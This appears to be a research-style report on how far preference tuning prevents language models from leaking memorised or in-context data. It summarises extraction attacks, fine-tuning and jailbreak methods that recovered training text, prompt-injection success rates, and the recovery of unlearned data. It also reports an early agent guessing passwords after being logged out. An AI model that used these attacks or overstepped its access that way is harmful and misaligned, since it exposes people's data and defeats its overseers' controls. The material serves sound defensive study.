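# Does preference tuning stop deployed language models from leaking data or taking harmful actions?

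## What preference tuning does and what counts as preventing harm

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. It produces text by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Preference tuning is a later stage of training in which developers use comparisons or scores of the model's responses to make the preferred kind more frequent. It includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse or avoid harm, for instance by declining to disclose private information. Organisations now connect language models to their email, files and databases, so they need to know how far they can rely on this training to prevent data leaks and harmful actions.

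### Text and demonstrations

Developers start with pretraining. They take a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The formula rewards only giving a high probability to whichever token comes next in the text, whether it is part of a public fact or somebody's home address. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contrasted this objective with the one developers care about, following instructions "helpfully and safely".

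Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good answers $y$ to sample prompts $x$, and developers train the model on them with the same kind of loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the demonstrations. This objective rewards the model for imitating them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors and a dataset of about 13,000 prompts were enough to get a model that answered questions instead of continuing them. But demonstrations contain only good answers, so they give no direct signal about which bad answers matter most.

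### Comparisons and the reward model

People often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert one. So for each prompt a labeller marks a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give every response a single score $r$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

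$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each response an even chance, and a gap of 4 gives the higher one about 98%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

It rewards scoring the labeller's choice well above the alternative. The labeller's reasons do not enter into it.

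The scores therefore reflect the judgement of a particular group of people following particular instructions. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When producing training data, they put helpfulness to the user first, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they mostly followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Those models date from 2022, and later ones refuse far more often. Tuning on general preferences can even increase privacy leakage. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured an average increase of 12% in small models from before 2025. Preference tuning includes safety training only if developers put it in the data.

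### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

The reward model can now grade the language model's own writing. In reinforcement learning the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts probability towards the ones that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

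where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the supervised stage. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from. Without it, training can end up at odd text that scores well and reads badly. In words, the objective rewards answers that labellers would probably like and that the starting model might plausibly have written.

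This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a simpler method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. That factor can be tiny, but it is never zero because it is an exponential. The ideal tuned model can therefore still give any answer the starting model could, though it gives low-reward answers less often.

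### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above so that it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant $Z(x)$ cancels, because only the difference between two rewards counts. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which tuning has changed the probability of an answer. The loss is then

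$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model, which serves as the reference. DPO has no explicit penalty for drifting from the reference model, but as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, including that model in the objective through $\rho$ limits drift. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly.

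The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can widen the gap while making both answers less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the lost probability can go to some third answer. Training a small model to prefer "No" over "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop came from pairs whose two answers were too similar in the model's internal representations. Removing those pairs prevented it, so the problem seems to lie more in data selection than in the method.

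### Written principles and policies

Two extensions reduce the dependence on human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) has a model criticise and revise its own responses using about ten written principles, and developers fine-tune on the revisions. A model then judges which of two responses better fits a principle. These judgements replace the human labels for harmlessness, and the reward model and reinforcement learning follow as before. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) trains the model on the content of the safety policy itself. Developers put the policy in the prompt and generate example answers with reasoning that refers to it. They then delete the policy from the prompt and train on what is left, so that the model learns to recall the rules and apply them before it answers.

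Both extensions improve the signal, but the result is still a set of probabilities. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small open models to reason about safety in this way and drew eight responses to each harmful prompt. For a significant share of the prompts where a single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe responses were also closer to what the model would have written before the training, roughly as one would expect from the exact solution above.

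Human comparisons also remain in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution and lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks.

### A request for a colleague's salary

A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. An employee asks the company's assistant what a colleague earns, and the assistant has already read the payroll record. Suppose for simplicity that the assistant either states the salary or declines and suggests asking the personnel department. Suppose also that before preference tuning, it states the salary 75% of the time and declines 25% of the time.

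Labellers prefer the refusal, and the reward model scores it 4 points higher. Under the exact solution, tuning multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^{4/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ that factor is about 55, and disclosure falls from 75% to about 5%. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is nearly 3,000, and disclosure falls to 0.1%. DPO has the same optimum. The tuned model starts out equal to the reference, so the initial loss on this pair is 0.69. When disclosure reaches 0.1%, the loss is about 0.02 and the pair's gradient weight is less than a twentieth of its initial value. If labellers choose the disclosure in about 2% of comparisons, as a gap of 4 implies, the gradients from the two kinds of comparison cancel at that point, and further training on the same data does not change the disclosure rate.

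A fall from 75% to 0.1% is a large gain. Real models can also give a third kind of answer, such as a salary band or a hint that the colleague earns more than the person asking. We can learn little about such answers from a single pair.

If the payroll record is instead in a database that checks the permissions of the person asking, an employee without access gets an error, and the salary never reaches the model. The model may still invent a number, but that would be a wrong answer, not a leak. Rewording the question doesn't help, because the check depends on the employee's permissions. Training changes how likely the model is to disclose a salary it has access to, while the permission check determines whether it has access. This works only if the database applies the employee's permissions. If the assistant logs in with an administrator's account, the lookup succeeds, and the salary is again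 protected only by training, with a 0.1% chance of disclosure.

### Where data can sit

The example turned on where the record was. There are three possibilities, and they call for different protection.

The first is the model's weights, its learned parameters. Training text that a model can reproduce from its weights is called memorised data. Weights have no access list for individual facts, so anyone who can query the model is querying all of it. The dependable remedy is to remove sensitive data before training, as OpenAI did when it filtered personally identifiable information out of the customer prompts it used to train InstructGPT.

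The second is the context, which is everything the model is given for a task, including instructions, files, messages and tool results. Once a confidential file is in the context, its full text is an input to every token the model produces, and only the model's trained behaviour and any checks on the output can keep the contents from the reader. Software has to apply permissions earlier, when it decides what to load.

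The third is connected stores, such as mailboxes, shared drives and databases. The model can reach them only by sending requests to other software, which can allow or refuse each one. A successful request puts the data in the model's context, where the store's permissions no longer apply.

### Four routes to harm

Data can leave any of these places, and harmful actions can occur, by four routes. The salary serves for all of them.

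- Ordinary use. A manager asks for a summary of a project's staffing, and the model includes everyone's pay because the figures were in the file. Nobody intended harm.
- A hostile user. An employee claims to be an auditor, or wraps the request in a fiction, until the model discloses the figure. An input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse is a jailbreak.
- Hostile content. The user is honest, but an email in the inbox contains planted instructions to forward the payroll file to an outside address. This is prompt injection.
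- The model's own initiative. An agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps with tools, meets an obstacle and gets round it in a way that nobody asked for. Anthropic's monitoring caught an early version of Claude Opus 5 guessing passwords after it had been accidentally logged out of a service.

Safety training aimed at one route to harm may do little to block another. A model that has learned to refuse a suspicious request for salaries may still include them in an innocent summary, or follow an instruction in a document its user asked it to read.

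### Reducing and preventing

A measure reduces a harm if it makes the outputs that cause the harm rarer. It prevents the harm if no model output can cause it while the measure works as configured. Preference tuning reduces harms but does not prevent them. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to think this will not change. It proves, within the assumptions of its framework, that if a model has any finite probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, with a probability that grows with the length of the prompt. Under those assumptions, training that weakens a behaviour without removing it is not safe against an adversary who chooses the prompts.

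The theorem guarantees that such prompts exist, but not that anyone can find them with reasonable effort. Most security officers would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure. The practical risk depends on that probability and on how many attempts attackers make.

Outer safeguards, meaning the filters, classifiers, permissions and monitoring around a model rather than its trained behaviour, can either prevent harm or only reduce it. Withholding a permission prevents the actions that require it, but a classifier that inspects text for signs of an attack makes errors, so it only reduces harm. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of prompt injection attempts succeeded against the model alone, and 0.18% succeeded when a detector also inspected incoming text. Published results often cover a model and its safeguards together, and the safeguards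 can make a considerable difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two configurations, with additional safeguards in Fable that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Testing one configuration therefore provides little evidence of how the other would do on those tasks.

### Repeated attempts

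If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For the assistant in the salary example, $p$ is 0.1%, so a single request is very unlikely to cause a disclosure. The chance of at least one disclosure is about 10% over 100 requests, 63% over 1,000, and above 99% over 5,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 requests, $p$ would have to be about one in 100,000.

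Ordinary tests can easily miss failure rates that low. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, pointed out that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They repeatedly sampled responses to queries that Claude models from 2024 nearly always refused, and found that many of these queries had a small but real chance of drawing a harmful answer. Willison (2026) discussed a challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. He took this as a sign that training has made such attacks much harder, but still advised against any deployment where one success could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Applying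 that limit to future attacks also assumes that the attackers will be no better than past ones.

The formula needs care, because real attempts are seldom independent with the same $p$. Some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose half of all targets fall to 0.2% of attempts and the other half never fall. The average rate is again 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts on each target only about 43% have fallen, not 63%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreak data from 2024 models. The formula held for each harmful prompt taken singly, while the average over many prompts rose far more slowly because a few prompts had extremely low success rates. Anthropic's injection tests of Claude Opus 5, run without outer safeguards, show how wide the gap can be:

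| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Expected if independent with equal $p$ | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 0.54% | 200 | about 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |
| Coding | 0.56% | 200 | about 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| Mixed agent tasks | 0.2% | 15 | about 3% chance of success | 2.0% |

In the computer-use test, all the successes occurred in one scenario, so the average would understate the risk for an organisation with a similar set-up.

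When a deployment answers many different queries once each, the probability of at least one failure is one minus the product of all the $(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of failure on query $i$. For a given average $p_i$, at least one failure is more likely when the probabilities are uneven. Jones and colleagues observed that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test is likely to miss.

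Attempts can also depend on one another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises later attempts based on how the target responds, so they are more likely to succeed than the first, and a success rate measured on first attempts understates the danger. When many copies of a model read the same planted text, it may work on most of them or on hardly any, so a thousand readings are not a thousand independent trials. Each failed attempt also gives the operator another chance to detect the attacker through monitoring and cut off the account, which lowers the number of attempts $k$ without changing the model.

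## Personal data memorised in training

Preference tuning can teach a model to refuse to give out a private person's phone number that it memorised in pretraining. But the number may still be in the weights, with the model only less likely to produce it. If so, a prompt or further training that the developer did not foresee may cause the model to reveal it.

### Two definitions of memorisation

Definitions of memorised data usually require the model to reproduce the text word for word, but they differ in who writes the prompt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguished two cases. Below, $X$ is the training set and $\mathrm{Gen}(p)$ is the text the model generates from a prompt $p$.

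- A string $x$ in $X$ is *extractable* if an attacker with no access to $X$ can construct a prompt $p$ for which $\mathrm{Gen}(p) = x$.
- A string $x$ in $X$ is *discoverable* if $\mathrm{Gen}(p) = x$ when $p$ is the passage that comes just before $x$ in the training data.

Extractability is closer to the real risk, but discoverability is much easier to test. A developer gives the model the first part of a training document and checks whether it produces the rest. Earlier studies that gave models about 50 tokens of context found roughly 1% of the training data discoverable. The two measures overlap only partly. When Nasr and colleagues attacked GPT-Neo 6B, an early open model, they recovered 1,799 of 5,010 strings known to be discoverable, as well as 618 that the discoverability test had missed.

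Researchers have to rule out coincidental matches. Nasr and colleagues required a verbatim match of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. An email address is far shorter, and a model can often guess one from its owner's name, so tests for personal data need other controls.

### Attacks on ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024

The best-known test of whether tuning protects memorised data dates from 2023, when Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the tuned model then behind ChatGPT. They used OpenAI's public interface, so the results also reflect any filters OpenAI had in place there. Because they had no copy of OpenAI's training data, they merged four large public training sets into a nine-terabyte corpus and searched it for 50-token stretches of the model's output. A match is strong evidence of memorisation, but output without a match may still be memorised, because OpenAI presumably used text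 that the corpus lacks. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, compared with 70 in the corpus, so their published rates are lower bounds.

Under an older attack, which prompts a model with random snippets of web text, gpt-3.5-turbo looked about 50 times more private than earlier models. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to copied passages. Researchers then found a kind of prompt that made the model stop responding in its conversational style and emit training data about 150 times more often than in normal use. This was also 3 times the rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the closest available model to the base model, which OpenAI had not tuned for conversation. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Of some 15,000 outputs checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised examples. OpenAI has since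 blocked this particular attack.

In a follow-up experiment, Nasr and colleagues gave each model the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens. The chat model did so for 3.5% of the passages and the instruct model for 75%. The chat model had memorised all of these passages, since it had already emitted them under attack. An auditor who ran this standard discoverability test on the chat model alone would have missed more than nine-tenths of them. The researchers suggest that the data survived tuning because pretraining lasts so much longer.

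Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) added a second attack, developed in late 2023 and early 2024, in an extended version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach the chat models to continue a given text instead of replying to it. Training on a thousand examples was enough, and it cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. The table gives the share of 1,000 outputs that contained at least one memorised passage. For the open model LLaMA2-Chat, it covers only the tuned model.

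| Model | As released | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on passages already extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| LLaMA2-Chat (70B) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

Very little of the extracted text was personal. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 produced phone numbers or email addresses in only three outputs, and GPT-4 in two. The version of LLaMA2 that Meta had not tuned for chat produced memorised text in 9.64% of outputs, well above the attack's highest rate on the chat version. The experiment doesn't show whether tuning had removed some of the data or the attack was too weak to extract it.

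### Copyrighted books before and after tuning

A cleaner test compares one model at successive stages of training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024 in versions from before and after tuning. They used copyrighted books, which are not personal data but whose correct text anyone can check. They gave the model plot summaries, drew 100 responses for each excerpt, and measured what share of a book's words the responses reproduced in runs of five or more. Phrases already in the summary did not count.

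The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book by this measure, with unbroken passages of up to 2,680 words. Tuning cut the share to between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the tuned model on novels by Haruki Murakami raised recall of books by other authors again, to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The model must have kept the text of those books through tuning, because it could not have learned it from Murakami's novels.

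The same fine-tuning made three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. In a test on one book, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, whereas machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text resembling the pretraining data restores the model's access to what it memorised during pretraining.

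The headline percentages are less dramatic than they sound because they count runs as short as five words. In the tests across authors, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Still, the results are well above the level expected by chance, based on comparisons with unrelated books, and a passage of more than 460 words identical to a published novel is not a coincidence. The bigger problem is that the finding may not carry over to personal data. Recall rose with a book's popularity (a rank correlation of 0.70 with its number of reader ratings), and a private address that appears on a single web page has far less exposure than a bestseller.

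Outer safeguards did not close the gap either. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, attacked four deployed systems in August and September 2025, without fine-tuning and with the providers' safeguards in force. Their target in the main comparison was the first Harry Potter novel:

| System | Jailbreak attempts before the model complied | Share of the book recovered |
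|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. Most of the team's other experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

### Reinforcement learning on harmless facts

The most direct evidence on personal data comes from *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026), which tested whether ordinary further training without any personal data could make memorised email addresses easier to extract. The training was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each answer by checking it against a known correct one. Developers now widely use this method to improve reasoning.

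The addresses came from the Enron corpus, a collection of workplace emails that a US regulator released while investigating the energy company. Zhang and Mireshghallah extracted pairs of names and addresses from the message headers, removed every address that followed a standard pattern, such as first name, dot, surname, and sampled 200 of the remaining pairs. They also invented 100 people with plausible Enron addresses and checked that none of these addresses appeared in the corpus, so a model that produced one would be making it up.

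They then trained three openly available, instruction-tuned models on 1,052 factual questions about obscure subjects, with answers from Wikipedia. The reward was 1 for an answer that contained the correct string, 0.1 for any other answer, and 0 for an empty one. None of the questions involved an email address. Before and after this training, the researchers gave each model a name and asked for the person's address, and also asked it for any Enron addresses it knew. They used several phrasings and counted the best result in ten samples per question. All the results are for the tuned models alone, without outer safeguards.

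| Model | Recall of the 200 addresses, before | After | Real addresses listed unprompted, before | After | Refusal rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0 | 16 | 86.33% | 81.20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 | 0.135 | 5 | 65 | 12.88% | 7.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 | 0.370 | 50 | 83 | 8.78% | 8.78% |

On DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models, recall rose from 31 of the 200 people to 74. The model recalled none of the invented addresses at any point in training, so it was not simply guessing more. When asked to list addresses, DeepSeek gave real ones 82.0% of the time before the training and 82.2% afterwards.

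The usual checks before a release would probably have missed this. A refusal test counts how often a model declines, and DeepSeek declined less than 9% of the time from the start. Most of its failures to reveal an address must therefore have been wrong answers. The training turned some of those into right answers, but a refusal test doesn't distinguish between them. Tests of general ability would probably have missed the change too. The researchers used 60 questions on geography, history and biology, and scores on these showed no sustained decline. Recall of obscure facts improved, which is what a developer would hope for from such training.

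Rewards for facts about one subject can change answers about another because all prompts share the same weights. An update that makes the model better at retrieving rare birthdays can also make it better at retrieving rare addresses. The exact solution for preference tuning, given earlier, applies to one prompt at a time and doesn't determine what happens on prompts outside the training set. Zhang and Mireshghallah also set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero. A positive penalty might have limited the effect, but they did not test one.

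The strongest evidence comes from DeepSeek. In the two Qwen models, the refusal rate fell by about 5 percentage points while recall rose by 4.5 and 8.5 points, so fewer refusals could account for part of the rise in recall. The researchers measured refusals at the checkpoint with the highest recall. If the recall figures come from the same checkpoint, they somewhat overstate what a typical run would do. The study also covers only one corpus and one type of data, English-language email addresses matched exactly. Enron's emails have been public for years, so the addresses in them may well appear in training data more often than most people's. It is unknown whether the results would be the same for medical details or home addresses.

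### How much apparent leakage is guesswork

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that researchers have greatly overestimated the leakage of personal data. If a prompt contains someone's full name, a model can often produce the right address by joining the name to a common email provider, without ever having seen it. The team measured how much of the answer a prompt gives away. For a prompt $p$ and a target $s$, the cue score is

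$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string shared by } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}$$

The score runs from 0, where the prompt contains none of the target, to 1, where it contains all of it. Adjusted versions handle email addresses and phone numbers. Success at a high score is weak evidence of memorisation, since a model could also succeed by guessing well from the prompt.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. Even when given the text that preceded the details in the training data, the largest model completed only 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. For emails, the average cue score was about 0.9 for successes and 0.5 for failures. When the team excluded prompts with high cue scores, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. When they supplied only a name or other details of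 the person, about 80% of the email addresses recovered were at very common public domains, chiefly Gmail, and closely followed the owner's name. The few phone numbers recovered that way were already in the prompt, as part of the person's email address. The models could also "recover" the details of people who were not in the training data when the cues were strong enough.

This is a serious objection to many older leakage figures. It applies much less to Zhang and Mireshghallah, who discarded the guessable addresses, included invented ones as a control, and found the same rise when the prompt named nobody. The two sets of results are also closer than they look, because Luo and colleagues studied older, fairly small models straight from pretraining. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's study, the smallest model leaked only one address in 200 before the extra training, and the high figures came from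 models dozens of times larger. Nasr and colleagues had likewise found more extractable text in larger models.

Google's results also suggest that leakage of personal data in ordinary use is rare. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the Gemma 3 models memorised less than any of their predecessors, and that Google saw no personal information in the memorised outputs. Google tested for discoverable memorisation in a sample of the training data, which gives good evidence about the average document but could easily miss a handful of exposed individuals.

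### Remedies that act on memorisation itself

Since tuning seems mostly to change what comes out, several other methods try to change what the model stores.

Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, is the defence that takes the fewest resources. It should reduce memorisation because models are much more likely to memorise text that they see many times. But in their 2023 attacks, Nasr and colleagues found little benefit when they compared versions of Pythia, a family of open research models, trained with and without deduplication. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the estimated amount of extractable text was only about 5% lower with deduplication, and the rate at which the model emitted training text rose from 0.45% to 0.58% of tokens. They attribute this to the coarseness of the deduplication. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding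 or Removing Personal Information* (2025) that removing some personal data can cause a model to memorise other personal data that remains. A filter that catches most addresses may therefore leave the rest more exposed.

Differential privacy offers an actual guarantee. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible resulting models,

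$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In words, the outcome of training must be almost as likely without any given example as with it. Developers achieve this by capping each example's influence on every update and adding random noise. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google trained a one-billion-parameter model this way from the start (*VaultGemma*, 2025). They used $\varepsilon = 2$, which means that a given example can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny $\delta$. They tested roughly a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without this protection had shown some.

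The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. The data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. By the standard rule for groups of examples, seven copies raise the bound from $e^{2}$ to $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, which is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee also weakens for someone whose phone number is on many web pages.

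Differentially private training also makes models considerably less useful. VaultGemma scored 11% on a trivia test, against 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size, and its developers judged it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in factual accuracy, with average scores of 39.5% and 50.4% on science topics. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole difference.

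Organisations that fine-tune a model on their own records face the same choice on a smaller scale. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TRAP*, using student essays, medical cases and invented job applications. Stopping training when performance on held-out data peaked removed much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details, which is what personal data tends to consist of. Differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Their own method trains two models, each on a different half of the data, and penalises the first wherever it becomes much more confident than the second. The idea is that both models can learn how a diagnosis follows from symptoms, but only one has seen a particular patient. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, this brought memorisation close to that of a model that had never seen the records, with little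 loss of usefulness.

Unlearning tries to remove specific data after training, such as when someone asks a developer to delete their details. Retraining without the data would work but costs too much, so most methods fine-tune the model to make the unwanted text unlikely. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, audited five such methods, two of which are forms of preference optimisation. They taught a model the details of 400 invented people, had it unlearn some of them, and then used full access to the model to look for those details. After unlearning with one method, the model gave nonsense when asked for a postcode, yet the auditors recovered up to 97% of the unlearned postcodes. The method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, where they were as easy to find as at the top.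 Other methods left similar traces. Anyone who can download a model's weights could run this audit, but it is not possible through a chat window alone.

Weaker attackers also have ways to recover unlearned information. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found that how much a model appears to have forgotten varies greatly with the language of the question. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists earlier studies in which rephrased questions or jailbreaks recovered the information.

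Newer methods target the model's internal representations instead of its answers. Shkabrii and Plant (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, train a model so that the representations it uses for prediction carry less statistical information about the tokens it should forget. They derive an upper bound that links this objective to the model's ability to reproduce those tokens, and they ran the method on models of up to 70 billion parameters. An audit with full access to the weights, like that of Hu and colleagues, would be a demanding test of the method.

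## Confidential data in the model's context

Developers can strip personal details from training data because a model seldom needs them. But an organisation puts confidential data, such as a staffing file, in its assistant's context because it wants answers that draw on it. Agents often need personal or confidential data to work effectively, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute explained in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). A model that passed on nothing from its context would leak nothing but would also be useless, so training has to teach it what to pass on and to whom.

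### Contextual integrity

The usual standard for judging whether a disclosure is a leak is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information from one party to another respects privacy if it suits the setting and the recipient. A flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as a promise of confidence. Changing any of them can turn a proper flow into a breach. For example, a clinic may send a diagnosis to a specialist who is treating the patient, but not to the patient's employer.

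A health note is harder to judge than the salary request in the earlier example, which was easy because the employee had no claim to the figure. Suppose a manager's assistant has a staffing file in its context. According to the file, an engineer called Dana has epilepsy and is changing her medication. Until March she works mornings only and must not be alone on the factory floor.

| What the manager asks for | What a suitable answer includes |
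|---|---|
| A summary for planning the next two months | Mornings only until March, and never alone on the factory floor |
| The same summary, to send to a client | The shifts the team can cover, with nothing about Dana's health |
| Notes for a meeting with Dana about her working conditions | Both restrictions, and the diagnosis only if she has agreed that her manager may know it |

A refusal would fail the manager in all three cases. Removing all medical information would also remove the warning about the factory floor, and Dana could get hurt without it. The file may not record whether she has agreed to share the diagnosis. People would also disagree about the first row, because a manager who knows about the epilepsy could help during a seizure.

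Preference tuning can in principle teach these distinctions, but labellers can recognise the suitable summary only if they can tell from the prompt who will read it and what Dana agreed to. Otherwise, they will probably prefer the fuller one.

### Tuning on general preferences

Li and colleagues found that their small models leaked more after preference tuning. In a very simple test of confidentiality, they told a model a piece of personal information, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it. They used 18 types of information with 100 examples of each, or 1,800 prompts in all. They tested three versions of Pythia, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B, all without outer safeguards. They tuned the models on a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

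The average increase of 12% appears to be relative, judging by how the team computed its other figures, so a model that leaked 50% of the secrets before tuning would leak 56% afterwards. Most of the increase came from training on comparisons, through reinforcement learning or DPO, and little came from the supervised fine-tuning before it. Li and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons, especially those about helpfulness, makes a model more likely to comply with the user's latest request without improving its understanding of why privacy matters. Their test gave the instruction to keep the secret first and the request for it last, so such a model would do badly.

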